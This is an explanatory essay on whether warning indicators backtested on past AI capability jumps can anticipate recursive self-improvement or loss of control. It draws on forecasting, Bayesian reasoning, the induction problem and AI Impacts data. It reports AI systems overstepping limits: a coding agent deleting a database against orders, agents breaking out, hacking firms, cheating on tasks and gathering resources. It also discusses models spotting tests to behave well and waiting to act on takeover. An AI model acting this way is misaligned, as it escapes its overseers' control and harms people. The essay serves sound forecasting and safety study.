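# What retrodicting past AI jumps shows about unprecedented AI events

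## Backtests, past jumps and events that have never happened

A warning indicator for AI is a measured quantity. When it rises or crosses a set level, people take that as a sign that a large change is coming or has begun. Examples are the computing power used in the biggest training runs, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and the length of tasks an AI system can finish by itself. AI companies tie some of their safety measures to such quantities.

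Indicators are usually tested against past events. Retrodiction means working out what an indicator would have shown about an event that has already happened. A backtest does this systematically over many past periods and counts the successes and failures. For AI, the past events available are jumps in capability that human researchers brought about. The events people most want warning of are AI systems taking over the research that improves AI (recursive self-improvement) and operators losing control of AI systems. Neither has a completed past case, so nobody can backtest an indicator on them. It is unclear how far a good record on past jumps is evidence that an indicator would give warning of either event.

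### One indicator and one jump

*When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes figures that can be used for a small worked example. They measure task length, the time a person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours. In the earlier trend, task length doubled every seven months.

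If task length doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. Suppose a forecaster calls a year a jump if task length grows by more than twice that factor, or 6.6-fold. The forecaster uses growth over the past year as the indicator, and warns of a jump in the coming year if that growth exceeds 6.6-fold. Assume also that task length followed the earlier trend in the year before March 2024. The backtest applies this rule at each date, using only data available by then.

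| Date of reading | Growth over the past year | Warning? | Growth over the next year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | about 3.3-fold | no | 22.5-fold | miss |
| March 2025 | 22.5-fold | yes | 8-fold | hit |

The hit rate is the share of jumps preceded by a warning, here one out of two. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which the indicator fired, and it cannot be calculated here because neither year was quiet. This is a serious gap, because an indicator that fires every year has a perfect hit rate but is useless for predicting when a jump will happen.

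The result also depends on where the forecaster draws the line. If a jump has to exceed three times the old trend (about 9.8-fold) instead of twice, the eightfold growth up to March 2026 no longer counts as one, and the hit in the second row becomes a false alarm. A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can get almost any record. (A strict tester would also check that forecasters in March 2024 already knew of the seven-month trend, and would want more than three models from one company.)

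The miss in the first row shows the difference between anticipating an event, which means signalling before it begins, and detecting it, which means registering it once it has begun. This difference matters more for new events than for old ones. The jump of 2024–25, when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived, showed up in the task-length figures only as it happened, so the indicator detected the jump but did not anticipate it. Detection may be good enough for a change that unfolds over years, but it may come too late to be useful for one that is over in months.

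OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, ties safety measures to capability thresholds. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI commits not to release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. A model can reach Critical for self-improvement in two ways, according to the wording quoted in the blog post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is AI bringing about a generational improvement in models at five times the earlier pace for several months. If "several" means six, models will have made about two and a half years of progress at the old pace by the time the lagging indicator is met. The post adds that OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement, so two observers could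 disagree about whether the indicator had been met. These thresholds may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What changes in each kind of event

A backtest that pools all jumps ignores differences in what changes when they happen. Those differences affect whether a record from one jump should hold for another.

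In a scale-up, companies buy more chips and gather more data but use them roughly as they did before. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Together, these trends produce the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing power of the largest training runs. Long, steady series like these are well suited to backtesting.

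A new training method may change the relation between computing power and capability, and forecasters may then have to estimate it again. But people still come up with the ideas, choose the experiments and judge the results. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts close to impossible to predict.

Before recursive self-improvement, the pace of AI progress depends on how many people work on AI and with what resources. Once it begins, the pace also depends on how good the AI already is, because AI is doing research too. A toy calculation shows why early indicators could miss this change. Suppose A is capability, starting at 1. Under ordinary exponential growth, A rises at a rate proportional to itself, dA/dt = A, which gives A = e^t. Adding a slight feedback, dA/dt = A^1.1, gives A = (1 − 0.1t)^(−10). At t = 1 the two curves stand at 2.7 and 2.9, a gap that noisy data would easily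 hide. At t = 5 they stand at 148 and 1,024, and at t = 10 the curve with feedback goes to infinity. Someone with only the early data could fit either curve. Real growth can't go to infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions such as slow experiments and scarce hardware to bend any such curve into an S-shape, but they say that nobody knows where the bend would come.

In a loss of control event, the AI system being measured may no longer cooperate. A system that works against its operators might behave well on a test because it recognizes the test, whereas the computing bill for a training run is the same whether or not anyone reads it.

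Genewein and colleagues sort their pathways a little differently, adding large groups of cooperating agents, but they also find that only scaling has historical data to extrapolate from.

The difference between familiar and new kinds of event is a matter of degree. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes candidate programs and an automatic scorer keeps the better ones. It has found improvements to chip circuits and faster ways to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in training and running AI models. People chose the problems and the scoring, so it looks like human research with a very good tool. But an AI system found ways to make AI more efficient, and Genewein and colleagues count it as a concrete form of algorithmic self-improvement. If the difference is this gradual, some evidence about the new kind of event may appear before the event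 itself.

### When would recursive self-improvement have begun?

A usable definition has two parts, each of which needs a test: AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, and each gain speeds up the next.

The best tests for the first part come from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quoted definitions going back to 1965, includes her milestones for the automation of any sector. Each milestone depends on what would happen if the humans or the AIs were removed. A sector reaches "adequacy" when AIs alone could keep it going, even with great difficulty. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans would, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed progress up. Parity in AI research is a reasonable reading of AI systems "doing the research". For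 the second part, observers would have to find that comparable gains were arriving at shorter and shorter intervals because of AI's share of the work, not just because of more money and chips. If both parts held, recursive self-improvement would have begun.

Current usage of "recursive self-improvement" is much looser in some places and stricter in others. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used it for the early signs Anthropic was then reporting that AI was helping to speed up AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark names both meanings in his newsletter, *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026). "Maximalist" recursive self-improvement is the autonomous design of a successor, and the "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in AI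 companies' productivity. Clark thinks the evidence supports the idea that the prosaic version has already started at Anthropic, though he does not call that evidence conclusive. Genewein and colleagues also define the term broadly, and judge that weak loops are arguably running.

The two definitions therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts. OpenAI says that its agents do three days' work for every one that its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Anthropic put the share of its research and development that AI leads at about 26 per cent, and the share on which AI collaborates at 90 per cent (Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*). On the prosaic definition, these numbers suggest that recursive self-improvement is in progress. On the strict definition, Scribner can report them and still conclude that it has not arrived.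 An indicator that signalled the event in 2025 would therefore count as a correct prediction on the prosaic definition, but on the strict one it would be at best too early to tell.

Other definitions in Cunningham's collection describe the result rather than the process. The economist William Nordhaus, for instance, defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. That threshold is easy to check but would be reached very late, because the change must first spread through the whole economy.

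### When would control have been lost?

Operators have lost control of an AI system when it acts against their intentions and they cannot promptly stop or reverse its actions.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows how far official definitions diverge with a real case, in which a coding system wiped a whole production database although its user had told it to change nothing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which arguably covers the database case. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, requires that AI operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The database case doesn't meet that definition, because regaining control was simple. The case also fails the second of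 the two checks above.

Stix and colleagues suggest distinguishing degrees of loss of control. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the main example. They put the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapting the figure from a US government risk assessment. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a backtester needs one like it to count events.

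Researchers also disagree about whose control could be lost and how. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They study only the active form, in which a system resists oversight, and leave out the passive form, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a much wider concept, under which people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence and the potential for this has long existed.

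Whether there is any past case to test on therefore also depends on how loss of control is defined. In *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues propose ways to detect loss of control from public traces, such as unusual network traffic, but concede that they could not validate these methods on real incidents "because none have been confirmed". By August, Axios was reporting that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach is a plausible first case under the EU definition, but the International AI Safety Report's definition covers only events with no clear way to regain control.

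### From past jumps to the new event

Anthropic's research agenda of May 2026, as TechRadar quoted it, included the question of how metrics of AI research and development might serve as early warning signals for recursive self-improvement. An indicator that fired before past jumps may not fire before this new event.

The inference assumes that whatever made the indicator rise before those jumps will also make it rise before the new event, and early enough to matter. Forecasters call it transfer when past reliability carries over to an untested event in this way. The backtest does not establish this assumption, and more backtests on scale-ups would not test it directly, because people did the research in every one of them. A good hit rate also doesn't show which event a warning refers to. Task length might climb just as steeply in a year of heavy spending on chips as in the first year of recursive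 self-improvement.

There are three main views on how much an indicator's past record is worth when forecasting an unprecedented event. Sceptics hold that the record is weak evidence, because the new event removes the conditions under which the indicator worked. Others reply that an indicator that has passed tests it could have failed still deserves more trust than an untested one, even when the event is unfamiliar. The third view is that forecasters should rely on an indicator only as far as they have tested the mechanism behind it and have reason to think that mechanism will still operate.

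## The case that past jumps say little about events of a new kind

Sceptics can grant an indicator a perfect record. Suppose it rose before every past jump in AI capability and never rose without one. Two hypotheses fit that record. On the "always" hypothesis, the indicator rises before any jump, whoever does the research. On the "until" hypothesis, it rises before jumps that human researchers bring about and stops working once AI does the research. The sceptical argument then runs as follows:

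1. People did the research behind every past jump, so a backtest covers only jumps that people brought about.
2. For those jumps, "always" and "until" make identical predictions.
3. Evidence favours a hypothesis over its rival only if the hypothesis made that evidence more probable than the rival did.
4. So the backtest leaves the odds between "always" and "until" where they were.
5. The two hypotheses disagree about recursive self-improvement, the very event that forecasters want warning of.
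6. Any confidence that "always" is the right one must therefore come from somewhere other than the backtest.

Step 4 is arithmetic. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Say that both hypotheses give the indicator a 90 per cent chance of rising before a human-made jump. Ten hits in ten jumps then have a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, on "always" and exactly the same on "until". The ratio is 1. A forecaster who thought "until" three times as likely as "always" before the backtest should still think so afterwards, and a thousand more hits would change nothing. (A backtest can still count against other rivals, such as the idea that the indicator rises at random.)

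Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one theory. The argument also applies to loss of control if "until" means that the indicator works only while AI systems are too weak to overpower their operators.

In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, the Substack writer elsiejang1 doubts that new evidence will separate the hypotheses as AI takes over more of the research, citing a January 2026 report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One group of views at the workshop was that AI would progress rapidly to superintelligence, and another was that it would plateau below human level in some key areas. CSET found that it would be hard to decide between them in advance using evidence, because each side can explain results that seem to contradict its view. If models can't operate a mouse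 and keyboard, optimists about progress blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If models automate more and more research tasks, their opponents reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

This kind of excuse is sometimes right. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's odd orbit, but Vulcan did not exist and the error was in Newton's theory. As elsiejang1 points out, nobody could have known beforehand which assumption to give up.

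### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The argument comes from David Hume, who asked in 1739 what justifies reasoning from things we have observed to things we have not. Bread has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to do so too. That inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. Hume concluded that logic cannot prove the principle, because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction, and that experience cannot support it, because every argument from experience already assumes it. He attributed the inference to habit and did not suggest that people could stop making it.

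Backtesting has almost the same problem as arguing from experience. A forecaster who defends backtests on the ground that indicators that did well in them have usually kept doing well is relying on a backtest of backtesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* (2006) makes the general point that citing the past reliability of induction in its own support begs the question.

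In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty. Even if the future resembles the past, one still has to decide in what respect. Goodman made up the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, say 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Emeralds first examined in 2050 will be green if they resemble past emeralds in being green, but blue if they resemble them in being grue. *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (Broadview Press, 2011) adds the word "grellow", which leads to a prediction of yellow emeralds by the same reasoning. Past cases can therefore support any prediction if one can make up any word to describe what they have in common.

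Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date by arguing that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" means blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a long record of use in predictions, which favours "green" but explains little about emeralds.

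"The indicator works until AI does the research" has the same form as "emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green if first examined before 2050 and blue otherwise. Each claim matches the ordinary hypothesis on every case so far but differs from it on later ones. However, people who doubt AI trends usually say what they think will change, whereas nobody has suggested why the year 2050 should matter to emeralds.

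### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the change in kind comes when an AI system could defeat humanity if it tried. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into a time before that point, when people can see failures and learn from them, and a time after it, when a failure kills everyone. An online supplement to the book argues that lessons from the first period may not carry over, because an AI that people can safely test doesn't see a realistic chance of taking over, while one that could defeat humanity does. A reader copied the supplement into the discussion under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

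One example is a co-worker, Bob, whom someone is considering making dictator of the country. Making Bob mock dictator of a town first is a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job. MIRI's *The Problem* uses the example of a candidate who wields power in a board game in front of the people judging. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls the same worry the "King Lear problem", because Lear had to judge how his daughters would use power from how they behaved while he still held it.

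Yudkowsky and Soares allow that researchers with a good theory of how AI systems think could learn something by simulating an opportunity to take over and watching what the system did. But using the simulation to predict what an AI would do with a real opportunity depends on that theory, which nobody can fully test until an AI has a real opportunity. If AI systems design their successors, researchers would also need a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next.

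MIRI gives two further reasons why warning signs might mislead. The first systems to attempt deception are bad at it, so observers may conclude that deception is harmless. And if developers reject candidate models whose reasoning looks dangerous, such reasoning may become harder to detect. An indicator that counted detected deceptions could then fall while the danger grew.

Yudkowsky says that gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty, and a commenter under Barak's post shows why with a toy model. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will act only when the estimate reaches 23 per cent. For 22 days its behaviour gives no warning. If the company can trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, the AI acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18 per cent. If the company then contains it, researchers have one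 failed attempt to study, but they still have to make sure that the AI won't act once its real chances are higher. The AI's behaviour changes in a day even though its capability grows smoothly. The model assumes that the AI has a threshold for acting, which a real system may not have.

### No comparable cases

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also distrust past data, but without assuming anything about the motives of AI systems. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they start from the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates a probability. An insurer pricing a car policy, for example, might use drivers in the same city. The estimate is only as good as the resemblance between the processes that produce the past cases and the new one. A coin toss resembles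 earlier tosses very closely. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20 per cent with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Political events leave much more room for choice. A Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor place human extinction through AI far beyond any of these. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of them bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They do accept one forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe, the frequency of huge asteroid impacts, which astronomers can estimate because they have seen thousands of small impacts and physics connects the two.

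Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record doesn't help either. An excellent record on elections, for example, would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. On AI milestones such as benchmark scores, however, they accept that past skill is evidence of future skill. So they distinguish familiar jumps from the event that people fear, much as the sceptical argument does.

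An ordinary forecasting record shows little about how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose one forecaster always states an event's true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes confident errors heavily. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

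Attempts to find a reference class anyway have produced widely varying answers. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, combined several classes and got starting probabilities for AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. This more than thousandfold range supports the complaint that the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class. Freitas Groff still considers the exercise a non-speculative reason for concern.

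This objection is weaker against warning indicators than against estimates of the probability of doom, because an indicator can be useful even when nobody can estimate the risk, as a smoke alarm is in a house. But people trust smoke alarms because engineers have tested them on real smoke, and nobody has tested an AI indicator on a real loss of control.

Recent forecasting results support one part of the argument and count against another. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, they are those of forecasting experts rather than AI experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public, and AI experts did better. Skill at forecasting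 elections and wars apparently carried over badly even to AI milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor were prepared to trust a track record on milestones, but they meant a record of forecasting milestones themselves.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Extrapolation can also fail while people are still doing all the research. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that past trends are often a good guide to tasks AI can already do passably but a poor guide to tasks it can't do at all.

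Erdil's evidence is a series of failed forecasts. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to tasks for which a programmer could write down rules. Neural networks that learn from data overturned that view within a decade. Economists then described AI as a "prediction machine", which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but not the generative models that followed. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that did not include answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

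The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast shows how a long-range forecast can depend on AI's present abilities. About 20 per cent of US tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models. Only 23 per cent of those would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. If automation cuts the cost of those tasks by 15 per cent, productivity on them rises by about 17.6 per cent, and the whole economy gains roughly 0.8 per cent over ten years. (Acemoglu's own figure is about 0.7.) Erdil considers this a fair estimate for slightly better language models, but the 20 per cent figure reflects what AI could do when exposure was measured.

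For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible and roughly how much computation they need. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so 10^24 operations should be enough for training. The largest AI training runs passed that level around 2023, but developers still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution can't have used more than about 10^45 operations to find one, and Erdil estimates that developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45, and that the developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030. Developers would then cover three of the fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives them a 20 per cent chance of success. Erdil halves this to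 allow for errors in the model. The calculation still relies on a trend, because the thousandfold growth is an extrapolation.

Todd's review gives Erdil some support. In March 2025 Todd projected where a "continuation of trend" would take AI by the end of 2026, and the figures turned out too low. But forecasters who expect acceleration can overshoot. The scenario *AI 2027* has AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities was roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they raised to about 75 per cent in July as more data came in. Erdil also lists failed extrapolations without counting the ones that worked.

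### One premise, opposite conclusions

All these writers hold that the past is a poor guide to the events that matter most, but they disagree sharply about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that years of well-behaved AI are no reassurance and that governments should stop the development of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same point to argue against alarm, and say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. Erdil uses it to argue against economists who expect AI to have small effects. Mechanize, the company Erdil later founded, has attacked Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no theory that data could refute, in a passage quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*.

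The shared premise, that past jumps are weak evidence about events of a new kind, doesn't favor any conclusion by itself, so each side adds another premise. Narayanan and Kapoor add that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the probabilities behind the restriction. A reader objected that the same uncertainty undermines their own claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. MIRI adds that most goals a superintelligent AI might have would be disastrous for humans. On that view, not knowing the AI's goal doesn't make the odds fifty-fifty, just as not knowing the winning number doesn't give a lottery ticket an even chance.

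If a warning indicator's past reliability doesn't carry over to events of a new kind, it gives no reason for alarm when it rises or for reassurance when it doesn't. Anyone who wants to discount only one of these readings needs an additional reason.

This challenge also applies to MIRI, which reasons from past jumps to an event of a new kind. It observes that AI has tended to quickly surpass human ability after matching it, as in the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best. MIRI argues that it would be "incredibly strange" if this pattern suddenly broke for new kinds of science. MIRI can consistently trust the trend in capability and distrust the trend in good behaviour only if it has a reason to expect the second to change but not the first.

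### What reason is there to expect a change?

Without some restriction, the sceptical argument would rule out all induction, because every future event is new in some respect. "The indicator works until AI does the research" fits the past perfectly, but so does "the indicator works until next Tuesday". A commenter under Barak's post remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that two situations can differ greatly while being alike in the ways that matter. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the backtest leaves a forecaster's odds unchanged, and nobody gives "until next Tuesday" serious odds. Sceptics therefore need a specific reason to give serious odds to the indicator failing once AI does the research.

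The reasons they offer vary a good deal in how far anyone could test them beforehand.

| Reason | Can anyone test it before the event? |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems gain a real chance of taking over, so misbehaviour starts to pay | Partly, by staging false opportunities |
| New AI systems differ internally from the ones that people studied | Yes, by trying methods developed on one generation on the next |
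| AI's own ability begins to set the pace of AI research | Yes, by tracking how much AI speeds up research |
| AI acquires abilities that current measures don't cover | Yes, by checking old forecasts against later abilities |
| No past event is similar enough | Only indirectly, by seeing how forecasts worsen as cases grow less alike |
| Nobody survives a failure to learn from it | No |

The last two entries are not really reasons to expect the relation to change. Without similar cases, a forecaster can't tell whether it will, and the deadliness of a failure makes an error more harmful but not more likely. The reason about misbehaviour becoming advantageous resembles the Lucas critique in economics, which concerns people who change their behaviour when policy changes.

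The claim that AI will come to set the pace of research is the easiest to monitor. CSET's proposed measures, as elsiejang1 lists them, include tests of AI research skills from engineering to choosing a research strategy. They also include signals from inside companies, such as how each company divides its research spending, whom it employs and how far its internal models are ahead of its released ones.

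The claim about takeover is harder to test, and Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares most on this point. He objects that their book assumes a sharp threshold between AI that isn't superintelligent and AI that is. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. If some of them were inclined to pursue hidden goals, people would see increasingly large failures well before one that could kill everyone. Humanity might still ignore them all, but it would have had "many shots and missed them all". Lawfare's critique of the book also lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions the book leaves open.

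Other participants in the discussion doubted that the failures would stay visible. One argued that as models get better at recognizing tests and developers train against the misbehaviour they catch, the observed rate of misbehaviour will fall to zero and look like progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, did not expect any incident in which an AI schemed against its own company, seized its data centre or won its leaders' trust, and was then caught and shut down. If he did expect such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think that people had several chances to learn how to control systems that powerful.

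Something close to it happened the following summer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These are the sort of visible, survivable failures that Barak predicted, although acquiring resources and breaking into other firms fall short of seizing a developer's data centre. They are evidence against the idea that misbehaving AI will show no signs until it can win. They are much weaker evidence about a more capable system that would wait until then, because the agents people caught had not waited.

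## The case that past successes still count, with a worked calculation

The sceptical argument involves only two hypotheses, "always" and "until", and a backtest can't change the odds between them. But a forecaster with an untried indicator also has to consider a third hypothesis, that the indicator is noise. Suppose the forecaster starts by giving "always" a probability of 10 per cent, "until" 30 per cent and noise 60 per cent, and that a noisy indicator would rise before half of all jumps by luck. In the backtest, the indicator rises before all ten jumps. That record has a probability of about 0.35 under "always" and under "until", but only about 0.001 under noise. The forecaster should now give "always" about 25 per cent, "until" about 75 per cent and noise less than 1 per cent. The chance that the indicator will work for a new event has therefore risen from 10 per cent before the backtest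 to about 25 per cent after it.

Further hits can't take the figure above 25 per cent. To go higher, the forecaster needs reasons to think that old and new events share causes, and there are some. AI systems that took over AI research would still have to train models on chips, run experiments and wait for results. Better successors would presumably complete longer tasks and score higher on benchmarks, so both measures should keep rising. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would probably need the same skill at long tasks that people already measure. On this view, a forecaster should give the record less weight to allow for whatever is different about the new event, but has no reason to ignore it.

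### Do weaker versions come first?

In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reason to expect AI progress to be continuous. He argued that someone will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, and that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He expected this because of competition, since if one company could build a system that transformed the world, another could have made a lot of money a little earlier from a slightly worse one. Christiano therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

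If this is right, recursive self-improvement will start in a mild form. In a debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano sketched a sequence in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. Forecasters could check which indicators had risen before the first doubling and use the results to judge warnings of the later ones. Christiano did allow that takeoff could be abrupt if people refused to use AI in AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

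Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions always exist but doubted that they come early enough, or look similar enough, to be useful. The first nuclear reactor, in 1942, was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining. A chain reaction dies away if each neutron produces fewer than one further neutron on average and grows if it produces more than one, so going from 0.999 to 1.001 makes an enormous difference. Yudkowsky thought that mediocre self-improvement might similarly precede the great kind by a month, or by an hour. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but far less than a tenth of human technology. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

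The reactor supports Christiano's case better than it seems to. Let *k* be the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. Below the critical point, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), neutrons. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The inverse of this total falls steadily towards zero as *k* approaches one. Enrico Fermi's team took measurements of this sort as they stacked the reactor layer by layer, and used them to predict when it would go critical. But they knew from theory what to plot. Someone who had waited for the reactor to produce a useful amount of power would have had no warning. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI research.

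The two men also disagreed about which quantities would change. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to look normal until the world ended, because regulation would keep early AI from transforming most industries. If he was right, people could see Christiano's version of the event coming by watching growth in world output, but not Yudkowsky's. They tried to find a nearer-term bet and failed. Christiano suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky was willing to consider only a bet on "literally anything else but that". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would arrive gradually, as agriculture and industry had.

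### Jumps in earlier technologies

Other technologies offer some evidence on how often progress departs from its trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

AI Impacts measured a jump by the number of years of ordinary progress that arrived at once. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, until a new invention took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted anything over ten years as a jump and anything over a hundred as a large one. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust",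 meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend rather than a surprise in messy data.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had a large one. Twelve had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps.

| Event | Quantity | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC) | height of structures | over 1,000 |
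| The steamship *Great Eastern* (1858) | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph (1866) | speed of a short message | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun (1918) | altitude reached | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | speed across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge (1931) | length of bridge span | over 100 |
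| Nuclear weapons (1945) | explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile (1957) | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (1987) | warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The figures at first seem to favour Christiano. Only about a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at any point in their history, and AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to have one, so the share among all technologies should be lower. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies, found 12 "big" jumps, and estimated that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the low base rate and finds none of the arguments for a higher figure for AI convincing, though it treats the question as open.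 The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years, but neither series runs past 2018.

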